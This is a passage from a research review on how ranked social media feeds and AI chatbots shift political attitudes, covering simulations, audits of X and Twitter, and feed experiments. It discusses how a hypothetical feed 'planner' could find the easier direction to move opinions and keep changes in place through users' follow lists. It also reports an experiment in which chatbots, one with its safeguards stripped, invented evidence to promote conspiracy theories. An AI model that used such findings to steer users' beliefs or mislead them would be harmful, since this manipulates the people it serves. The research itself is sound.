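Political campaigns give a more realistic test, because their organisers are trying to change what people think. If negative messages were generally more persuasive, attacks on an opponent should win more votes than praise for a candidate. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined the results of 111 studies and found no reliable evidence that attacks won votes, although they were somewhat easier to remember. Attacks could lower opinions of the target, but they tended to make people like the attacker less too. Negative campaigns slightly reduced trust in government but did not generally reduce turnout.

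Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *The small effects of political advertising are small…*, which reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, the political advertisements changed opinions of candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and attacks did not work noticeably better than positive advertisements.

In the worked calculation, a campaign could attack its opponent if hostility was easier to produce than warmth. These studies suggest that attacking has little or no advantage for a campaign that signs its own messages, partly because voters blame the attacker. A feed might avoid this blame because it shows hostile posts by other people, and its users may get angry at those people or at the group under attack without thinking about the feed.

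### Friendly and hostile messages from AI

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. This could make it harder for a chatbot to build trust than to damage it. But people who doubt that a message is authentic may still accept what it says. For example, a user might think a chatbot's compliment is insincere and still accept its argument that the other party's supporters are decent people.

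The effect may also depend on whether readers are thinking about AI. Warm words usually count as evidence of goodwill partly because they take effort to write, and AI reduces that effort. Yet in an experiment with 647 people, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that readers formed overly positive impressions of people who sent them written messages, even though using AI to write was widespread. In an account for the University of Michigan, the researchers say they gave volunteers the same kinds of message with different information about who wrote them. People who knew that AI had written a message called its sender lazy or insincere. People told nothing about who wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who believed that a human had written every word.

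An openly artificial companion might therefore find it harder to seem sincere than an undisclosed bot posting under a human name. Rules that require AI systems to identify themselves could weaken friendly messages more than hostile ones if the asymmetry Dunn reports also appears when a label reveals that an AI wrote the message.

The direction in which people's opinions move more easily depends on the attitude and the setting. People probably lose trust in a distant institution more easily than they gain it, while their opinion of someone's ability may improve more easily than it worsens. A planner that learned from its users' reactions could find the easier direction for each topic without any general theory of negativity. Opinions of a politician's honesty and ability might be a suitable pair of topics for approximating the swap test with real people.

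## Outrage and hostility in ranked feeds

If users react slightly more often to negative posts, a system that ranks posts by expected clicks will show them more of these posts, even if it doesn't plan ahead. Researchers have simulated this process and tested parts of it on real users. Different studies measure which posts people see, what they write, or how they feel about the other side afterwards.

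### A simulation of French political Twitter

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *CAN FEW LINES OF CODE CHANGE SOCIETY?*, simulated Twitter users who follow and share one another's political posts. They took the starting network, the users' opinions and their posting habits from French accounts in the autumn of 2021. On each simulated day, users behave as follows:

1. They publish new posts, a fixed proportion of which are negative.
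2. They scroll through their feed and stop to read some posts. Negative posts are more likely to make them stop, by a factor that differs between users.
3. They may share a post they have read. The further the author's opinion is from their own, the less likely they are to share it.
4. After sharing a post, they move part of the way toward its author's opinion.
5. If they have recently read too much that they disagree with from one account, they unfollow it and follow another account nearby in the network.

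The fourth rule is the one used in the worked calculation. Step size differs between users, but each user's step size is the same for negative and positive posts. The simulated users therefore pay more attention to negative posts without being moved further by them.

The recommender learns to predict which posts each user will share, and uses those predictions to rank posts from the accounts the user follows. Chavalarias and colleagues built three versions. The first uses only whether a post is negative and how often the user has shared negative posts before. The second uses only popularity data, including how often the user has shared the same author's posts. The third uses both kinds of information. The baseline is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

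They measure the result with an overexposure ratio:

Γ = negative share of the user's feed / negative share of all posts by accounts the user follows

If 40 percent of the posts by those accounts are negative but 50 percent of the posts in the feed are, Γ is 1.25. Chavalarias and colleagues call the overexposure that a recommender causes *algorithmic negativity bias*.

After a simulated month, all three recommenders had overexposed users to negative posts. The sentiment-only version had the largest effect, showing users 26 percent more negative content on average than the chronological feed did. For some users, the overexposure was more than 300 percent. The journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2024), repeats this figure in its abstract.

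The average ratio is better evidence about ranking than the extreme cases. About 3.1 percent of users had a ratio above 3.5 with the chronological feed, compared with 2.6 percent with the sentiment-only recommender, so ranking can't be the only cause of such high ratios. A ratio above 3 is also possible only if less than a third of the posts by the accounts someone follows are negative. Users with such high ratios saw far more negativity than those accounts produced, but not necessarily more than other users saw.

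### How sorting enlarges a small difference

Chavalarias and colleagues also simulated 25,000 users on an artificial network and varied the strength of their negativity bias. Overexposure appeared as soon as users had any bias, and its size barely depended on how strong the bias was.

Sorting can explain this. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 100 posts a day, half of them negative, and the user has time to see 30. The user shares 2.1 percent of the negative posts they see and 2.0 percent of the others. A feed that ranks posts by how likely the user is to share them, based only on whether they are negative, will put all 50 negative posts first. All 30 posts the user sees are then negative, so Γ is 2. If the user shared 4 percent of negative posts instead, the order would be the same and Γ would still be 2.

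A small bias would have a small effect if the feed instead chose posts at random, in proportion to their predicted share rates. About 51 percent of its posts would then be negative in the first case and 67 percent in the second, giving ratios of 1.02 and 1.33.

Sorting enlarges the difference less when a feed uses more information to rank posts. If predicted share rates range from 0.5 to 8 percent depending on the author, an extra 0.1 percentage points for negativity reorders only posts that were nearly tied. The strength of the bias would then matter more. Most large feeds use many kinds of information, so the result for the sentiment-only recommender is probably close to a worst case.

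All three recommenders predict what a user will share, without accounting for how a shared post will affect the user's opinion. On the network taken from real accounts, the most negative feed did not produce the most divided users. The sentiment-only recommender left opinions about as diverse, both within and between groups of users, as the chronological feed did. The two recommenders that used popularity made opinions more alike within groups and more different between them. The most useful predictor for these two recommenders was how often a user had shared the same author before, so they tended to show users authors they already agreed with.

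On the artificial network, where users had two months to form new connections, algorithmic ranking did increase ideological division as well as negativity. Both versions of the model use a circular opinion scale, because anti-system activists in France connect the far left with the far right. Division here therefore means that groups drift apart, not that users become extreme.

Ranking also changed who had influence. Users who posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the most-shared 1 percent of users as among all users. Users who never posted negative content disappeared from that top group under all three recommenders. But the chronological feed also favoured negative authors, because readers were more likely to stop at their posts.

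### What Twitter's own ranking amplified

The same researchers then examined real feeds in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023). Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their screens. The researchers compared these tweets with everything published by a large sample of the accounts each volunteer followed.

Twitter's ranking raised the proportion of negative tweets by 5.8 percent, well below the 26 percent in the simulation, though the two studies define negativity differently. It may also have raised the proportion of positive tweets, by an estimated 2.0 percent, and it lowered the proportion of neutral ones by 8.7 percent. The audit suggests that Twitter favoured emotional tweets in general, and negative ones only modestly more than positive ones.

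The effect was much larger for toxic tweets, meaning insults, threats and obscenities. Their proportion rose by 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37.6 to 60.8. Only about 2.2 percent of the tweets published by the followed accounts were toxic, so the increase would have brought them to roughly 3.3 percent of the timeline.

Toxic tweets received more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, but 10 to 20 percent fewer retweets and quotes. A recommender that maximised only shares, like the simulated one, would therefore probably have ranked toxic tweets lower. Twitter's score also counted other reactions, and gave replies much more weight than retweets. Whether ranking favours hostility can depend on which reactions the operator counts.

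Replies can't be the whole explanation, because the feed reduced tweets with the highest reply rates by 97.4 percent. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter may stop recommending popular tweets after a while to make room for newer ones. Their volunteers were self-selected and used Twitter on a computer, so the figures may not hold for all users.

### When the same goal leads to the centre

A feed optimised for engagement need not make its users more extreme. Davidson and Ye (2025) give a counterexample in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, which simulates 500 users of a feed of short videos about a single topic. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and each video has a fixed position on the same scale. The feed favours videos that the user has liked and watched for longer, and those popular with other users.

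Users watch more of a video if it is on their side, and more still if they and the video both take strong positions. The proportion they watch is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × opinion × video's position))

and their opinion then changes to

new opinion = 0.9 × [w × video's position + (1 − w) × old opinion] + 0.1 × initial opinion

Someone who starts at 0.2 watches about 73 percent of a video at +1, which moves them to 0.73. They would watch half of a neutral video, at 0, which would move them to 0.11.

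Davidson and Ye varied the number of positions that videos could take without changing how the feed chose videos. With only two positions, −1 and +1, users moved strongly toward the two ends. With three to nine positions, one video usually became popular with everyone and opinions gathered around it. This reduced extremism most when one position was exactly neutral. With 11 or more positions, most users could find videos close to their existing opinions, which changed little.

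The users were equally easy to move in every case, and equally easy to move left or right. The available videos and the feed's preference for popular ones determined where opinions ended up. In a separate set of simulations with 11 positions, polarisation increased when popularity had less than half the weight in the feed's choices and decreased when it had more.

A planner might not settle on the neutral video. Users watched more than 90 percent of what they saw when there were two extreme positions, but only about 50 percent when a neutral video took over. A feed with three positions could regain most of the lost watch time by never showing the neutral video, so a planner that maximised watch time would be rewarded for leaving it out. Davidson and Ye's feed does not use this strategy because it responds to past likes, watch time and popularity, and does not predict how its choices will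 change users.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that even a perfectly neutral user watches only half of a neutral video, which Davidson and Ye acknowledge as a limitation. The model's users are also extremely impressionable, since a single video can move someone by a quarter of the scale. Davidson and Ye report similar patterns but a much smaller effect when users are less impressionable.

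### How likes teach people to express outrage

In the French simulation, each user writes a fixed proportion of negative posts, but real users can learn what to write from the reactions they get. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and ran two experiments with a total of 240 participants. When people received more likes and shares for expressing outrage, they became more likely to express it again.

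People also copied those around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on whether users expressed it, perhaps because users could already see that outrage was normal.

This study measures the outrage people express. Someone may learn that angry posts do well and write more of them without becoming angrier or thinking worse of the other party. The rewards also come from other users, not the feed. But a post can't collect many likes unless people see it, so a feed that promotes outraged posts can increase the reward for writing them.

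A ranked feed can therefore increase hostility both by choosing the most hostile of the available posts and by encouraging people to write more of them. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one detects only the first effect. If ranking has already made people write more hostile posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison will understate ranking's full effect on hostility.

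### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

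The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from those in the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
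| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The first three rows describe exposure and, like the French audit, show that the algorithm promoted hostile tweets. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets, and got similar results. The researchers had expected the increase in readers' happiness, because companies test their algorithms for whether users come back, but they had also expected anger to fall.

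The ratings of the two political sides come closer to measuring attitudes, but participants gave them immediately after reading each tweet, including tweets they might otherwise have scrolled past. The ratings show how people react to a post, and it is unclear how much of that reaction remains a week later. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They found that a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation.

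The last two rows show that what people react to differs from what they say they want. Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the platform when they had the ranked feed. Yet participants were less keen to see the political tweets the algorithm chose than those in the chronological feed. Engagement is therefore poor evidence that users want the hostility they get.

Milli and colleagues next ranked tweets by *stated preferences*, using participants' answers about which tweets they wanted to see. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then selected each person's ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 available. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's algorithm chose.

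Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The proportion of tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, and the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's own selection. Ranking tweets by what readers say they want may therefore reduce the attacks they see on their own side but not those on the other side.

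Milli and colleagues improved the result by choosing the less hostile tweets when scores were tied, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the proportion of tweets from the reader's own side. There were only three possible scores, so ties must have been common, and the rule for breaking them had a lot of influence. Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected about half of the posts in this test. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would be glad to see.

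### Adding and removing hostile posts

To find out whether people respond more to added hostility than to reduced hostility, researchers have to change the feed in both directions and measure attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this in the experiment on X described earlier, published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

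A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6 percent of participants' feeds before the experiment changed them. The extension moved these posts but didn't delete any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

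The table compares the two treatments, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Warmth is in degrees, relative to a control group. The last row divides the effect after the experiment by the change in exposure, assuming the two are proportional.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, during the week | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
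| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Effect after the experiment per 10% change in exposure | +0.23 (0.02 to 0.45) | −1.07 (−2.07 to −0.07) |

The total effects after the experiment differ in size by only 0.37 degrees, but the intervals imply that the true difference could be anything from about 2.7 degrees in favour of warming to 3.4 in favour of cooling. For the same change in exposure, added hostility appears to have about 4.6 times the effect of reduced hostility, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish an asymmetry. The two figures in the last row differ by 0.84 degrees, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.9, so the true effects could be equal.

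The posts also differed in their politics, because the extension pushed down all hostile posts from either side but inserted only posts that agreed with the participant's politics. A Democrat in the group with more hostility saw extra attacks on Republicans, while a Democrat in the other group saw fewer attacks on either party. If attacks on Republicans cool Democrats' feelings toward Republicans more than attacks on Democrats do, the inserted posts would have a larger effect per post than those pushed down, even if adding and removing the same post had equally large effects.

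Piccardi and colleagues did not add friendly posts about the other party, and removing a hostile post is not equivalent to adding a friendly one. A direct test of asymmetric updating would add hostile posts to one group's feeds and the same number of friendly posts to another's, after checking that people found both kinds equally convincing.

The experiment is still the best evidence here that ranking changes an attitude, because participants used their own feeds and rated the other party in general rather than their reaction to one post. Most participants (74.2 percent) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The researchers estimate that each effect is about as large as three years, or slightly more, of change in Americans' feelings toward the other party.

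The changes in engagement were not statistically significant, but most were in the direction that would lead a feed ranked by engagement to show more hostile posts. The group shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in its control group. The group shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent in its control group. The favouriting rate also rose with more hostility and fell with less. Daily visits, however, were slightly lower in both treated groups than in their control groups.

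Even a clear increase in reposts would not establish a payoff asymmetry, because participants might have been reposting the inserted hostile posts. Researchers could check this by stopping the insertions and counting how often participants reacted to ordinary posts over the following weeks.

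## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues moved selected posts within a feed that X's algorithm had already ranked. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) changed the whole feed by switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. Switching it on made political opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less conservative.

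This looks like hysteresis, a change that remains after its cause is gone. The researchers explain it largely by which accounts people follow, so the beliefs themselves need not be hard to reverse.

### The two switches

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. An algorithm ranked the posts in the "For you" tab, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow. The "Following" tab showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The final sample was 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one.

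The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. This assignment created two experiments, one for each starting feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 580 moved to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Among those who started on the algorithm, 1,841 moved to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Participants received $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for the final survey, and about 85 percent said they had used that feed always or most of the time.

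Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and inflation, objected more to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and held more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Dolan (2026) reports that Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called these effects small by the usual conventions.

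Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, also in the conservative direction. Engagement fell by a statistically insignificant 0.06. Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of party loyalty and hostility between parties. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

The table shows the results for all four groups as percentages. The first row is an average score for sharing Republican policy priorities, and the other rows are proportions of people.

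| | Stayed chronological | Moved to algorithm | Moved to chronological | Stayed on algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from the other three, which are close together. This pattern is expected if using the algorithm shifts people's opinions and leaving it doesn't shift them back. Widmer pointed out to Dolan that these effects appeared after seven weeks, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for years. By then, the people who moved to the algorithm already resembled those who had been using it all along, so the effect may level off quickly. But people chose their original feeds, so comparisons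 between the first two columns and the last two are weaker evidence than comparisons within each pair.

Participants answered the questions about policy and current events only in the final survey, so the "shift" is a difference between randomly assigned groups rather than a measured change in each person's opinions. This matters little for estimating influence, because the group that stayed on the chronological feed shows how opinions would have developed without the algorithm.

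### How a follow list can preserve a change

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, at 33.0 and 32.0 percent. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. Political activists wrote 27.3 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3 percent in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent in the chronological one.

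Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect persists as follows:

1. The algorithm shows someone posts by activists they don't follow.
2. They follow some of these activists.
3. If they later return to the chronological feed, it includes everything that those activists post.
4. They keep reading similar arguments, so their opinions have little reason to move back.

Evidence for the second step comes from the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Those who moved to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, but no more likely to follow liberal activists, even though the algorithm promoted both about equally. The researchers had follow lists for only 270 people who moved to the algorithm, so the increase from 8.0 to 11.7 percent in following any conservative account amounts to about ten people.

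The extension provided evidence for the third step because it recorded the chronological feed even for people using the algorithm. After seven weeks, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, and only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If they were spread across the four groups like everyone else, about 70 of them had moved to the algorithm.

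This can produce hysteresis even if people update equally in both directions. Suppose a user's chronological feed has 100 posts a day, 15 of them conservative. While using the algorithm, the user follows two conservative activists who each post ten times a day. When the user switches back, the chronological feed has 120 posts a day, 35 of them conservative, so the conservative share has risen from 15 to 29 percent.

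We can apply the rule from the worked calculation here with a single step size, counting conservative posts as 1 and all others as 0. The user's attitude settles on average at 0.15 with the old follow list and 0.29 with the new one. Switching off the algorithm leaves it at 0.29 because the user keeps the new follow list. If the user unfollows the two activists, the attitude returns to 0.15 as readily as it rose, because the rule depends only on the current attitude and the posts the user sees.

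Persistence of this kind would also help a planner. In the worked calculation, a planner sometimes had to keep showing people posts to hold an attitude in place. The accounts people follow can hold it in place without those posts, so a planner that could predict whom people would follow might be able to maintain some changes with few further posts.

The follow list is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moving to the algorithm raised anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4 percentage points, twice the increase in the proportion of people who followed any conservative account, although some people who already followed one may have added more. The algorithm also shows people posts by accounts they never follow. An experiment could test whether the effect persists because of the follow list or because people changed their minds, by switching the algorithm off for everyone and restoring the old follow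 list for a random half. If only that half returned to their earlier views, the follow list would explain the persistence.

### How firm is the asymmetry?

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, even though that group was about three times as large as the group that had it switched on. The difference in significance alone doesn't establish that the two effects differ, but the results for switching off are compatible only with a change in the index between about 0.03 in the liberal direction and 0.06 in the conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off could therefore have undone at most about a quarter of the 0.12 shift.

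If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would sum to zero. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives a sum of 0.14, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.05 to 0.24, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's supplement includes a formal test of the same hypothesis. For engagement, the same calculation gives 0.09, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.21. This interval includes zero, so the change in people's use of X may have been fully reversible, even though the change in their opinions was not.

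Even if the two effects really differ, the reason could be that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older than those who started on the algorithmic feed, more likely to have a college degree (63 percent against 56) and more likely to use X for hard news (73 percent against 68). If people who stick with the default pay less attention to political posts wherever they see them, the algorithm may never have changed their opinions. Switching it off would then have no effect, even without hysteresis.

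Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences they didn't record, such as a stronger desire for control among people who choose their own feed. People who had to change feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out, but the researchers' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the results.

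The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, which would have been the most direct test. Some accounts of the study overlook this. Nature Asia describes effects that "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and the introduction to an interview with Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, in T-invariant's *Social Networks* calls the shift irreversible. The people whose opinions the algorithm measurably shifted were still using it when they took the final survey. Nobody knows when the people who left it had started using it, or what they believed before then. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the team can't say how long the effect lasts.

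It is unclear whether the team planned to separate people by the feed they had used before. Hodler (2023) registered the experiment in advance in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, and the public part of the entry describes a single comparison between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, with no such split. The team may have planned the split in the hidden part, but Widmer told Dolan that they hadn't expected such a one-directional result.

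If we combine the two groups in proportion to their size, the algorithm's average effect on the index is only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. That average would be the wrong measure if hysteresis is real, because it mixes people the algorithm can still change with people it has already changed. The effect of switching the algorithm on remains significant after a simple correction for testing two groups instead of one, which would raise its P value from 0.004 to 0.008. The result is good evidence that the algorithm shifted opinions among people who started on the chronological feed, but there is weaker evidence that such a shift would last after the algorithm is switched off.

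No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2026, although several related studies have. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed and finds that users' engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across the accounts they follow. Its simulated users see posts only from accounts they have already reposted, so the simulation can't test whether an algorithm changes whom people follow.

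Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a rival to X, in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. William Brady, whose earlier research showed that people learn to express outrage through likes, led the study. Feeds ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content, while people had a positive experience with chronological feeds and feeds designed to show more varied posts. The results support the finding that ranking changes what people see, but the experiment didn't test whether the effects reverse.

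Researchers may now be able to test the follow-list mechanism more cheaply. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's two feeds using accounts run by language models, each of which keeps the same political orientation and instructions throughout. Researchers could let such accounts follow people while using the algorithm, then return them to the chronological feed and record how its content had changed. This wouldn't measure human beliefs, but it would show how much of the change in content the follow list could preserve by itself.

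### Did the algorithm seek the shift?

The experiment can't show why X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the team could not tell whether X had designed the algorithm to favour one side or whether conservative posts held people's attention for longer. She saw indirect signs of the second explanation, since the algorithm promoted activists on both sides but people started following only the conservative ones. That may also have happened because people interested in liberal activists already followed them. In the chronological feed, liberal activists wrote 12.9 percent of posts and conservative activists 8.4 percent.

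Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favoured the engagement explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argued that a system optimised for attention can change political attitudes as a by-product, and that the direction depends on which content is popular at the time. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

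Musk's influence is still hard to rule out. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of real users shortly before Twitter became X. The algorithm gave Musk disproportionate exposure, and accounts gained more visibility if he replied to or reposted them, or if they posted agitating content. A ranking system could produce this pattern just by responding to the attention Musk attracts, so it doesn't show what anyone intended.

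Whatever the reason for the promotion, nothing in the experiment suggests that the algorithm planned to change users' opinions. The 0.14 increase in engagement doesn't establish a payoff asymmetry, because people may simply have enjoyed the posts in the algorithmic feed more. Those posts averaged about 13,200 likes each, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed.

The experiment also doesn't show that people move more easily toward conservative opinions than toward liberal ones, because no group received a feed that pushed equally hard toward liberal opinions. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably. Zhuravskaya attributes this pattern to messages working best on people who are already inclined to believe them or are in doubt. If that is right, a feed that promoted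 liberal activists more strongly might move Democrats and independents toward liberal opinions just as easily.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known earlier experiment, by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. During the 2020 US election, they moved consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. According to the magazine Reason, they saw more political content and more potential misinformation, but less uncivil content. After three months, their political attitudes and level of polarisation had not changed significantly.

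Facebook's algorithm may have influenced politics even though the Meta study found no effect from switching it off. If the algorithm had already changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, both might remain after three months without it. The experiment on X suggests this possibility because it also found no effect from switching the algorithm off. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* also criticised the expectation that a three-month break from the algorithms would change people's opinions on subjects such as immigration and healthcare.

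The two null results are consistent with each other, but they don't prove that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier effect. An algorithm that never influenced anyone would produce the same result when switched off. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and compare them with similar people who stayed off it. Even that comparison would miss any effect of ranking on what other users write, a limitation that Milli and colleagues note in the Meta study.

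Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts can partly test whether followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence. If they do, deactivation should have larger political effects than a chronological feed, because it removes posts from those accounts as well as the algorithm's recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues point to two experiments that fit this prediction. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and deactivating it before the 2020 election reduced self-reported support for Trump, although the second result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. But leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, advertisements and a large part of the day's screen time, any of which could be responsible.

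### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply. Platforms don't have to make the version without profiling the default.

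If the follow-list explanation is correct, this right protects people best before the algorithm has influenced them. Someone who chooses the chronological feed on their first day never sees the recommended activists. If they switch after five years instead, the new feed is free of profiling, as the law requires, but it still shows posts from the accounts they followed during those years. Many of those follows may have come from recommendations, so the feed isn't the one they would have had without the algorithm.

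The default matters more because the effects aren't easy to reverse. In the X experiment, three-quarters of people were using the default feed when they joined. A regulator could require platforms to ask new users to choose a feed before showing them any recommendations. For existing users, a platform could record which follows began with a recommendation and offer to remove them all at once. This would bring the feed closer to what it was before, but it would also remove accounts that people had come to value, and it wouldn't undo any change in their beliefs.

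The chronological feed is not neutral either. On X, its share of posts from news organisations was more than twice that of the algorithmic feed, while on Facebook and Instagram it increased exposure to potential misinformation. Platforms can also change how the chronological option works. X's "Following" tab now ranks posts by popularity unless the user opens a menu and sorts by most recent.

A regulator might try to check whether the right to an unprofiled feed is working by surveying people before and after they switch to one. Judging by the evidence from X, their opinions would hardly change. The survey couldn't show whether the algorithm had never influenced them or its influence had persisted after the switch.

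## AI conversations that argue for and against conspiracy theories

No group in the X experiment received an equally strong push toward liberal opinions. Researchers can make pushes in two directions more alike by using a chatbot, keeping the model and its instructions the same and changing only the side it argues for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

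Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that either promoted or debunked the theory. Participants sent four or five messages on average, then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so promoting a theory usually meant misleading someone.

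The researchers chose which way each chatbot argued, so the results measure how far one conversation can move people in each direction. They can't show which way a planner would push, because the chatbot received no reward for anything participants did later.

### Average changes in belief

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that developers had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third gave that model an extra instruction to use only accurate claims in its arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

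The table shows the average change in belief in points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Chatbot promoted the theory | Chatbot debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | −12.1 (−14.1 to −10.1) |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | −12.9 (−15.0 to −10.8) |
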